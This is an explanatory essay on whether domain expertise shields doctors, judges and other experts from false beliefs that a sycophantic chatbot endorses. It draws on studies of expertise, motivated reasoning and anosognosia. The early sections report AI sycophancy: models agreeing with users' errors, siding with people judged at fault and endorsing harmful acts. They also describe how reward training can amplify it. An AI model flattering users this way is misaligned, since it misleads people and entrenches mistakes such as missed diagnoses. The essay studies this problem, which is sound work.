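# Does Domain Expertise Protect Users from False Beliefs Reinforced by AI?

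## What does it mean for expertise to protect against a false belief?

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when it comes at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model might endorse a wrong answer, praise a weak plan or take the user's side in a quarrel after the user reveals which reply they want. Many people assume that doctors, scientists, lawyers and other skilled users can protect themselves from sycophancy. Such users have *domain expertise*, which here means skill and knowledge in a particular field, gained through training and practice with feedback.

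Suppose a physician sees a 58-year-old man with a burning pain behind the breastbone. The pain began after a heavy meal and his first electrocardiogram looks normal, so she concludes that he has acid reflux, but the pain is coming from his heart. Before sending him home, she describes the case to a chatbot and mentions that she thinks it is reflux. It replies that her reasoning is sound. This is *false confirmation*, in which an AI (or a colleague) agrees with a judgment that the person had already got wrong. Her training could still help her catch the mistake. She may sense that something about the man does not fit, and she knows that one normal electrocardiogram does not rule out a heart attack and which blood test to order. But she had the same training when she first concluded that it was reflux.

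"Protection" can mean two things here. An expert may hold fewer false beliefs about her field to begin with, or she may be better than other people at dropping a false belief once a chatbot has endorsed it. Suppose a physician misjudges 5 cases in 100 and a layperson misjudges 40, and 90% of each person's errors remain after a chatbot agrees with them. The physician ends up with far fewer false beliefs (4.5 against 36), but she is no better at resisting false confirmation. Her lower total is a reason to trust her diagnosis over the layperson's, but to decide whether physicians can safely use a sycophantic model, we need to compare the 90% with the share of errors that would remain if they used an honest model.

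AI companies face that decision. A *validation safeguard* is a feature meant to stop a model from endorsing a user's false belief. It differs from a restriction on dangerous information, such as a refusal to explain how to make a poison. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for example, OpenAI promised to refine its training and its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy. To relax such safeguards for experts, a company would first have to know which users are experts. Usually it has only *claimed expertise*, a credential that a user states and the chatbot cannot verify.

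### What expertise consists of

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler distinguish expertise from intelligence because people acquire expertise through experience and training. They add that it leads to superior performance that the expert can reproduce. The physician's ways out of the false belief show three parts of expertise: she recognises patterns, has background knowledge, and knows how to check.

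Recognition is the part that psychologists have studied most closely, and the standard account of when to trust it came from two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his studying the flaws in intuitive judgment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. The paper cites one estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out babies with a developing infection before blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not say how.

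Such intuitions deserve trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. If either condition fails, experience builds confidence without skill. A review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think professionals typically have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some tasks within a job and unskilled at others, and neither they nor an onlooker can easily tell which tasks are which.

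Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out and made his predictions come true. The example predates chatbots, but it applies to sycophantic ones. A sycophantic model answers within seconds, but its answer depends partly on what the user already thinks, so it is poor evidence about whether the user is right. A professional who treats those answers as feedback is practising in a worse environment than the one she trained in.

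The physician also can't rely on how sure she feels. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right, and Kahneman and Klein doubt that experts can judge their own calibration well by introspection. Correct and mistaken intuitions feel alike. Confidence often depends more on the internal consistency of the information than on its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people overconfident. A chatbot that restates the physician's own case for reflux in better prose adds this kind of repetition. Some exceptions count in favour of expertise. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically decline to judge matters outside their competence, a habit Kahneman and Klein connect with fields that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

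### Three situations

How much any of this helps depends on where the error comes from. In the simplest case, the AI introduces it. If the physician had suspected a heart problem and the chatbot had proposed reflux, the conflict between the two answers would have warned her. Experts ought to do well here, since Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice anomalies among the marks of real expertise. A layperson with no view of the matter has no answer to compare with the AI's. The main threat is *automation bias*, in which people accept a machine's output over their own judgment or contrary evidence. Operators tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so an expert may fail to use the knowledge that would catch the error.

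When the physician has already reached the wrong diagnosis by recognition and the chatbot agrees with her, there is no clash to alert her. She would have to check her answer, which takes effort, and nothing in the conversation prompts her to do so. Experts don't always use the checks they know. In an early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, statisticians and methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes by intuition and got them wrong, although they knew the rules that would have corrected them. Matters can be made worse by *motivated reasoning*, which is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion that one wants for reasons other than its truth. A physician at the end of a shift, for example, has a reason to want the diagnosis to be reflux. She may also have a *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, and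 so see no need for a check that she would urge on a junior colleague. If she keeps talking and the model keeps validating her, her confidence in the false belief may grow with each exchange, a process known as a *delusional spiral*.

Expertise is tested hardest when the false belief is about the user's own mind or body, as when a physician has chest pain or a psychiatrist is entering a manic episode and feels better than ever. The person judging is then also the patient, and the illness may damage the judgment needed to detect it. *Anosognosia* is unawareness of one's own illness or deficit, caused by the condition itself and not by a wish to deny it. Psychiatrists use *insight* for the opposite state, in which patients recognise that they are ill and that their symptoms are symptoms. A psychiatrist has seen what sleepless elation turns into and may recognise it early, or may be better at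 finding other explanations for it. Clinicians also get almost all their practice with feedback from other people's illnesses. A chatbot depends on the patient's own account, whereas a colleague could examine the patient and would not have to accept that account.

### Why models agree

Chatbots can learn to flatter users without their developers intending it. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer usually trains it further on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the people comparing answers prefer agreement, even slightly, the reward model learns that preference too. They may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

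Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 responses that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the rest. Approval training therefore increases agreement only on some prompts, and in their account it amplifies a bias that must already exist in the human preferences. They also describe most earlier evidence linking approval training to sycophancy as observational.

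In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) partly blames a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because trial users liked it. This slightly favours trained judgment, though the testers were evaluating the model and had no belief of their own at stake.

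### What agreement does to ordinary users

Sycophancy covers several behaviours, which researchers measure separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, uses one test for how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another for how often it mirrors the user's opinions, and a third for how far it protects the user's "face", or desired self-image. The best evidence on how agreement affects ordinary people concerns the third, social kind. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people.

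The study tested the models on three sets of material and counted how often a response endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do, excluding responses that took no clear side. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models 48% more. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, they endorsed the act in 47%. The much-quoted overall result, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is close to the plain average of 48, 51 and 47, so it appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio.

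In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and been judged at fault by the community, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants who received approval rated themselves more in the right than those who received disapproval, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the two imagined conflict experiments and 1.0 in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval. Even so, they rated the approving replies as better, trusted their source more and were more inclined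 to return to it.

These differences are large for a single exchange, but they compare the effects of approving and disapproving replies. There was no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live experiment, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the facts. Nobody had judged who was right in those real conflicts, so participants who became more convinced that they were right were not necessarily more mistaken. The imagined cases are better evidence of false confirmation because a verdict existed for them.

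The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models show the same tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and the tests showed no significant trend since 2024. However, a Stanford study suggests that newer models agree with users more than earlier ones did, even though they have almost stopped inventing references, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report for the Russian outlet TechInsider.

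Cheng and colleagues checked whether the effects varied with age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and familiarity with it. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on their judgment, which suggests that an expert's scepticism about chatbots may not protect them. The closest measure to expertise was knowledge of AI, which the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines as the number of AI models a participant had heard of. This knowledge did not reliably change the effect. In one experiment, participants who made wider use of AI lost somewhat less of their willingness to make amends, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

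The preprint concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible, whether or not they are technologically naive; the *Science* version says "almost anyone". Neither claim rests on a test of domain expertise. The preprint's list of measures includes neither occupation nor education, so the analysis could not distinguish a family therapist or professional mediator, whose expertise covers such quarrels, from anyone else. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, Mikel Galar, a computer scientist at the Public University of Navarra, called for checks on other kinds of user.

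## Are experts less prone to believe what suits them?

Psychologists and legal scholars have long studied whether training protects people from motivated reasoning, a problem that is close to sycophancy but doesn't require a chatbot. The two problems occur together whenever a chatbot endorses a conclusion the user was hoping for.

There are two rival predictions. The first is that experts' preferences should sway them less than a layperson's would, because experts know what counts as good evidence in their field and have practised applying the same standard to welcome and unwelcome results. The second is that experts' preferences should sway them at least as much, and possibly more, because skill gives people better arguments for whatever they already want to believe. Someone who knows a lot about research methods, for example, can find more faults in a study she dislikes and more excuses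 for one she likes.

To decide between them, researchers need to measure how far people shift towards the answer they prefer, not just how often they are right. They usually do this by holding the evidence constant and changing which conclusion the person would like.

### Does skill with numbers make bias worse?

The best-known evidence that skill makes matters worse comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They tested 1,111 American adults for *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers, and then asked them to interpret a small table of results. For some participants the table described a trial of a skin cream. For others it described cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The task is harder than it looks, as a worked example in *Cognitive support for political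 partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) shows:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of the 128 without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. Many people conclude that gun control made crime worse because they don't compare these proportions. They see only that 223 is larger than 107, or larger than the 75 cities with gun control where crime didn't rise. If the researcher swaps the two column headings, the numbers stay the same but the right answer is reversed. The researcher can therefore give people with the same political views two equally difficult versions of the problem, one with an answer they will like and one with an answer they will dislike.

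Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Numeracy helped a good deal with the skin cream table, which 75% of participants in the top tenth for numeracy read correctly, but only 57% of that group read the gun table correctly. On the gun table, highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points. Neither group showed a meaningful political gap on the skin cream table.

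When the right answer was unwelcome, highly numerate people did about as poorly as everyone else, but when it was welcome they did much better. Kahan and colleagues think that people accept a quick reading of the table if they like what it implies, and do the arithmetic only if they don't. Less numerate people may also want to overturn a reading they dislike, but they are less able to. A professional who checks a chatbot's answer only when it contradicts her would be using her skill just as selectively.

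However, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the original evidence that numeracy widens the gap was not very precise. Most later attempts to find the effect have failed or produced mixed results. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the test with an analysis they had fixed in advance. Some researchers describe their result as mixed and others as a failure to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent success, in an Australian sample, six failures, and three mixed results, one of which is the 2021 replication.

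Kahan and Peters blamed some of the failed replications on small samples that did not represent the American public. A 2017 guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, also questioned whether one of the earliest, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication, because their study mainly tested a way of reducing bias.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address the complaint about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population, and one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was good enough. They kept the numbers from the original table but spread participants across five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate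 participants also did better, by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That is the reverse of the original finding, though the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

Alternatively, people may have been relying on their prior beliefs about the facts rather than defending their political side. Someone who has read a lot of evidence that gun control reduces crime has some reason to double-check a table that suggests otherwise. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants about these beliefs. Participants were about 6 points more accurate when the result matched what they already believed, but political identity still had an effect of about 8 points after the researchers controlled for those beliefs.

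The replications support motivated reasoning, but not the claim that numerical skill generally amplifies it. The evidence also doesn't show that skill removes the bias. In the largest test, numerate people made fewer errors overall, but their politics influenced their answers about as much as other people's did. This is the same pattern as the physician who misdiagnoses fewer cases but is no better at dropping a wrong diagnosis. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment with two fictitious climate studies. Numerate participants were better at telling the two results apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people's attitudes influenced their answers.

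### Judges and politically charged cases

Numeracy is a general skill, and the people in these samples were members of the public, not professionals reading evidence from their own field. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) compared 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers and 284 law students with 800 members of the public. All participants imagined being a judge and ruled on two cases involving ambiguously worded laws.

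In one case, the law prohibited leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had put the water out for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who wanted the water for themselves while building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that the law forbade it. Depending on the version, the centre either gave out information on abortion services or counselled women against abortion. None of these political details affected what the law meant.

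The researchers also asked a few questions about values, such as whether participants favoured hierarchy or equality. They could then estimate how much likelier a person was to find that someone had broken the law when that ruling suited the person's values. Among members of the public with hierarchical, individualist values, 77% ruled against the aid workers and only 41% against the construction workers. Those with egalitarian, communitarian values leaned the other way, with 52% ruling against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. Averaged over both cases, the shifts were as follows:

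| Group | Participants | Shift towards the congenial ruling (percentage points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

This is the strongest evidence in the literature that expertise protects people from motivated reasoning. The gap between judges and the public was 27 points, with a margin of 14, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The margins still allow for a bias of up to 7 points for judges and 16 for lawyers. The researchers calculated that the judges' results were 20 times more consistent with no shift than with a 10-point shift, but less than 3 times more consistent with no shift than with a 5-point shift. The student result is too imprecise to interpret with confidence, though it fits with students having acquired part of the skill.

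Kahan and colleagues attribute the judges' resistance to "situation sense", a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. Through training and practice, lawyers learn to see which features of a case matter, much as Kahneman and Klein's chess masters do with positions on the board. A lawyer who reads about the police officer recognises the familiar question of whether a law against "knowingly" breaking a rule excuses someone who didn't know the rule existed. Once she sees the case that way, the centre's view of abortion no longer interests her. Lawyers did almost as well as judges, so the protection probably comes from legal training and experience in general, not from a judge's habit of neutrality.

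The same judges and lawyers showed no such resistance on non-legal questions. They rated the risks of global warming, nuclear power, marijuana legalisation and several other things on an eight-point scale, and their answers divided along the lines of their values, as the public's did. The sizes of the divisions varied between groups, but not in a way that suggested legal experience was helping. Kahan and colleagues call this "domain-specific immunity". Whatever the judges had learned, it was not a general habit of setting their preferences aside. (Confident claims outside one's own field raise further problems, which a later section takes up.)

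Two features of the design limit this result. The experiment could only detect a bias that pushed judges with different values in different directions, so a bias shared by all judges would have looked like agreement. In an earlier study by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, judges reached different outcomes depending on whether a party was sympathetic. Kahan and colleagues interpret this as a shared professional sensibility, and they consider the rulings consistent with the law, but it might also be a shared prejudice. The experiment's cases were also hypothetical, so nobody had hired the participants and they had no earlier ruling to defend.

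### Experts who work for one side

Expert witnesses usually work for one side. In American courts, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often assess how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution and defence can each hire their own. Studies of real cases have found that opposing experts tended to score the same offender in ways that helped the side paying them. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so these studies cannot show that being hired changed anyone's judgment.

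Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues got around this problem by deceiving their participants, as they describe in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offender files, and led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the researchers attracted experienced, practising experts by offering free training. Everyone scored the same four files from old cases using two standard instruments: Hare's Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.

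Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. These specialists were using their profession's tools on the kind of file they handle at work, so the result rules out any broad claim that domain expertise makes people immune to motivated reasoning.

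The experiment doesn't show that expertise is useless, because it had no group of laypeople, who might have been swayed even more. It also had no neutral group, so the researchers could not say whether the prosecution's experts had moved up, the defence's had moved down, or both. The experts were probably not lying, but they may have wanted to please the client, or they may have read the file with the client's question in mind and noticed different things. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* distinguishes this kind of influence on an expert's thinking from deliberately slanted testimony, which professional guidelines forbid.

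### Researchers with the same data

Many scientists have political views on the subjects they study, and two experiments on peer review suggest that those views affect how they judge other people's work. Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about student activists that were identical except for the conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers rated the paper more highly when it found that the activists had higher well-being. Finseraas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Norwegian researchers, using a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. Reviewers rated the same research design more highly when the conclusion had left-liberal implications.

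In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for the same tendency in how researchers produce results. They reanalysed an earlier project in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, received identical data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

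The average results of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams were close, at 0.014 and −0.019 on the study's scale, but the teams differed more at the extremes. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% for the pro-immigration teams. When Borjas and Breznau controlled for the teams' academic disciplines and experience, the gap in the averages grew to 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of results to the 63rd. Five research design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two camps. Each team could choose from many ways of setting up the analysis, so their results could differ without anyone falsifying anything.

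Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argued that they depended on how the original analysis had classified academic disciplines. The classification effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates ran against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored those teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), they also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no detectable effect in 81. The other three were the original authors' preferred version and two close variants.

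Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that nothing in the critique required them to change their conclusions. They have a reasonable argument for taking discipline into account, since a sociologist's training may shape both her politics and her methods. Still, the effect is weak evidence because it barely appears in the raw data and vanishes when four of the 71 teams are added back. The researchers' political views also weren't randomly assigned, so even a solid correlation could have had another cause. Nor is it obvious which answer a supporter of immigration should want, since, as a reader of the blog post pointed out, some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

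Both sides agree that trained researchers who started from the same data and the same question got very different answers. With that much freedom, a preference could influence the result even if everyone followed good method. The two sides disagree about whether that happened here. The peer review experiments are better evidence that experts' preferences matter, because the experimenters controlled which conclusion each reviewer saw.

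### Why experts seldom notice

Because of the bias blind spot, professionals are unlikely to notice when a preference is influencing them, and so are unlikely to correct for it or hand the decision to someone else. The psychologist Emily Pronin, who helped to name the blind spot, argues that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward. Since motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, they find no bias and conclude that they are being objective.

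Intelligence does not seem to help. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) described several well-known biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. Participants typically thought other people were more prone, and this blind spot was at least as large, if anything slightly larger, in those with higher cognitive ability. Someone who is less biased than average would be right to say so, but the researchers also gave participants tasks that elicit the biases. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding them, so admitting that one is prone to bias is not much protection either.

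That study concerned general ability, so it doesn't show whether professionals learn to see their own biases through their work. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. About 71% agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science, but only 52% said the same of their own specialty, and 26% thought that bias affected their own judgments. Many also believed that examiners could reduce bias by willpower. The survey did not test the examiners' work, so it couldn't establish how many were wrong about themselves. Still, it seems unlikely that bias could be a problem across the field without affecting most examiners' judgments.

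Murrie drew a similar conclusion from his experiment. He says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively, and in Medical Xpress' *Forensic experts may be biased by the side that retains them* (2013) that their biases had left them "less objective than they thought". This is his interpretation rather than a separate measurement of what each expert believed, but it is consistent with the survey.

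### When training helped

The judges and the forensic experts were working within their fields, so domain expertise alone can't explain why only one group resisted. One difference is how much the task left to individual judgment. The judges had to answer a narrow legal question about the meaning of a word, and they had learned in their training that the parties' politics was irrelevant to it. The forensic experts had to decide how well a personality description fitted a man they knew from a file. In Murrie's experiment, the two sides differed more on the psychopathy checklist, which relies heavily on the rater's impressions, than on the Static-99R, which consists mostly of facts such as age and previous convictions. The title of Palo Alto University's article is consistent with this explanation, since flawed evidence gives an expert more to interpret.

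Kahan and colleagues discuss an older study by Redding and Reppucci in which judges decided whether to admit evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime, and whether the penalty was constitutional. The judges' politics did not affect their rulings on the evidence but did predict their views on constitutionality. Kahan and colleagues do not count this as bias, because constitutional questions require value judgments. That may be fair, but it also means that the judges resisted the influence of their politics where legal rules already specified what to exclude.

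The motives also came from different sources. The judges' politics were unrelated to their task, whereas the forensic experts' allegiance came from theirs. No experiment has yet varied both the motive and the amount of discretion, so we can't tell which matters more. Kahan's lawyers would be a good group to test. They were nearly as impartial as the judges when they imagined themselves as judges, but the study didn't give them a client to argue for, which is how lawyers spend most of their careers.

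A professional who asks a chatbot to check her own conclusion is in some ways more like the hired expert than the judge. She has a stake in the answer because she has already committed to her conclusion and may have told a patient or client. When a clear rule answers her question, such as whether one normal electrocardiogram excludes a heart attack, she knows from her training what to check, whatever she hopes to find. She has much more room to favour the reading she prefers when she has to weigh an ambiguous history, and the survey of forensic examiners suggests that she will probably not notice herself doing it.

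## Can experts tell when their own mind is impaired?

The forensic examiners who overlooked their own bias had healthy brains, and a colleague with a good argument might have persuaded them that they were biased. In anosognosia, however, the illness itself stops people from noticing that anything is wrong.

### How people lose awareness of an illness

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word *anosognosia* for stroke patients' unawareness that one side of their body was paralysed. About 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side have it soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition*. They are not necessarily confused about anything else. Gainotti (2026) notes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that someone with several disabilities may be unaware of one and fully aware of the others.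 The brain therefore seems to monitor different abilities at least partly separately, rather than through a single system in the frontal lobes.

One influential account, the Cognitive Awareness Model, explains awareness as the result of a comparison. Suppose a stroke has paralyzed a man's left arm and he tries to lift it. His brain has to register what the arm did, compare that with what he intended and what he believes he can do, and revise the belief if they don't match. If the stroke has also damaged the system that makes this comparison, he doesn't sense the error, so he has no reason to check for one and goes on believing that his arm works.

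Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* that patients sometimes recognise they have done badly on a test just after taking it, but don't update their long-term picture of themselves. That picture dates from before the illness, so Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020) call it a "petrified self" in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*. Estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's dementia have anosognosia range from 40 to 91%, depending on how severe the dementia is and how researchers measure awareness. In a long-running American study that Cacciamani and colleagues describe, relatives reported increasing difficulties over the years while the patients' own ratings stayed about the same.

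In Alzheimer's disease, awareness of memory problems can rise before it falls. *Trajectory of Unawareness of Memory Decline* studied 2,379 members of a registry for an inherited form of the disease that typically causes dementia at about 49. About 14 years before that age, members were unusually alert to memory lapses, whether or not they carried the gene variant. Only the carriers then lost awareness, reaching anosognosia about six years before the expected onset of dementia. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies and found signs of a similar rise and fall in other forms of the disease, though the studies used very different methods. A physician in the early, worried phase could use her knowledge to get herself tested, but some years later she might see no reason to.

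Psychiatrists describe a similar problem in psychosis and mania as poor insight. It affects about 50–80% of people with schizophrenia, according to *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia* (Chen and Gao, 2026). Full insight means recognising the illness, recognising its symptoms and accepting the need for treatment, and a patient can do some of these without the others. The cause of poor insight is less clear than that of anosognosia after a stroke. People in a manic episode often feel unusually well, so they lack the distress that leads most patients to see a doctor.

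Denial can look like anosognosia from outside. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a person in denial partly recognises the problem and is trying to cope with it, whereas a person with anosognosia sees nothing to cope with. *To Know or Not to Know* says that clinicians suspect denial when a patient becomes anxious or angry, argues back, or tries to avoid the subject when someone raises it. The two can still be hard to tell apart. Prigatano, Russell and Meites (2024), in *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases*, describe two people with mild cognitive impairment. Both reported no memory problem at first, but only one had classic anosognosia. Babinski had already noticed that some of his unconcerned patients had dreaded paralysis for years, and Gainotti thinks that damage to the brain's control of emotion may leave some patients unable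 to bear the truth. Medical knowledge might help someone in denial, because she is partly aware of the problem, or it might give her better counterarguments.

### A neuroscientist with brain tumours

Barbara Lipska directed the brain bank at the US National Institute of Mental Health and had spent decades studying schizophrenia. Her best-known work showed the importance of the frontal cortex in the disease. She describes her own illness in Washingtonian's *I'm a Neuroscientist Who Studies Mental Illness* (2018).

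One morning in early 2015, her right hand disappeared from view when she moved it to the lower right of her keyboard, and reappeared when she moved it left. She thought of a brain tumour at once. She had already had breast cancer and melanoma, which both often spread to the brain, and she knew that a tumour in the area that controls vision was the most likely explanation. She pushed the thought away and searched online for drug side effects, but she also went to her doctor. A scan the next day found three tumours.

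By June, after radiation and immunotherapy, she had more than a dozen new tumours and severe swelling. The largest new tumour, the size of an almond, was in her frontal lobe. She had gone running with hair dye dripping down her neck and got lost in the neighbourhood where she had lived for 20 years. She snapped at her grandson until he was close to tears. She wedged her car under a truck, tore it free and drove away. She saw none of this as a symptom. She told herself that she was irritable because of her rash and because she was tired of being ill. When she couldn't fit through the car park exit, she assumed someone had rebuilt it. When her husband was horrified by her appearance, she wondered what was wrong with him. When her oncologist came into the emergency room looking devastated, she thought he didn't understand how well she was. She kept working full-time for much of this period.

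Lipska's case shows that expertise is not always enough, but a single case can't show how often experts fail or whether someone without her training would have done any worse. She recognised one brain tumour within moments, yet a few months later, with the same knowledge, she missed the effects of many. The comparison account predicts this difference, because the first tumours affected her sight and the later ones affected the judgment she needed to interpret her own behaviour.

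There are other possible explanations. Lipska's loss of vision was sudden, while her personality changed over weeks, and gradual changes are harder for anyone to spot. Her family included a physician and a neuroscientist, and they were slow to raise the alarm too. In Motherboard's *Brain Tumors Caused This Neuroscientist to Lose Her Mind*, Lipska says that she never had hallucinations or disordered thought, the most characteristic symptoms of the disease she studied. Her expertise was also in animals and brain tissue, and a psychiatrist who saw disinhibited patients every week might have noticed the change sooner. Lipska could describe her experience only because she recovered, which is rare with so many tumours. In GBH's *The Neuroscientist Who Lost Her Mind Returns From Madness* (2018), she says that her family had a more terrifying time than she did because she didn't realise what was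 happening.

### Do education and ability preserve insight?

Patients with psychotic disorders who do better on cognitive tests are only slightly more aware of their illness, so knowledge and intelligence seem to offer little protection against losing insight. Nair and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis, which Chen and Gao summarise, combined 72 studies of 5,429 people with these disorders. It found correlations of 0.13 to 0.20 between insight and performance in different areas of cognition. If we picked two patients at random, the one with the better test score would also have the better insight about 54 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

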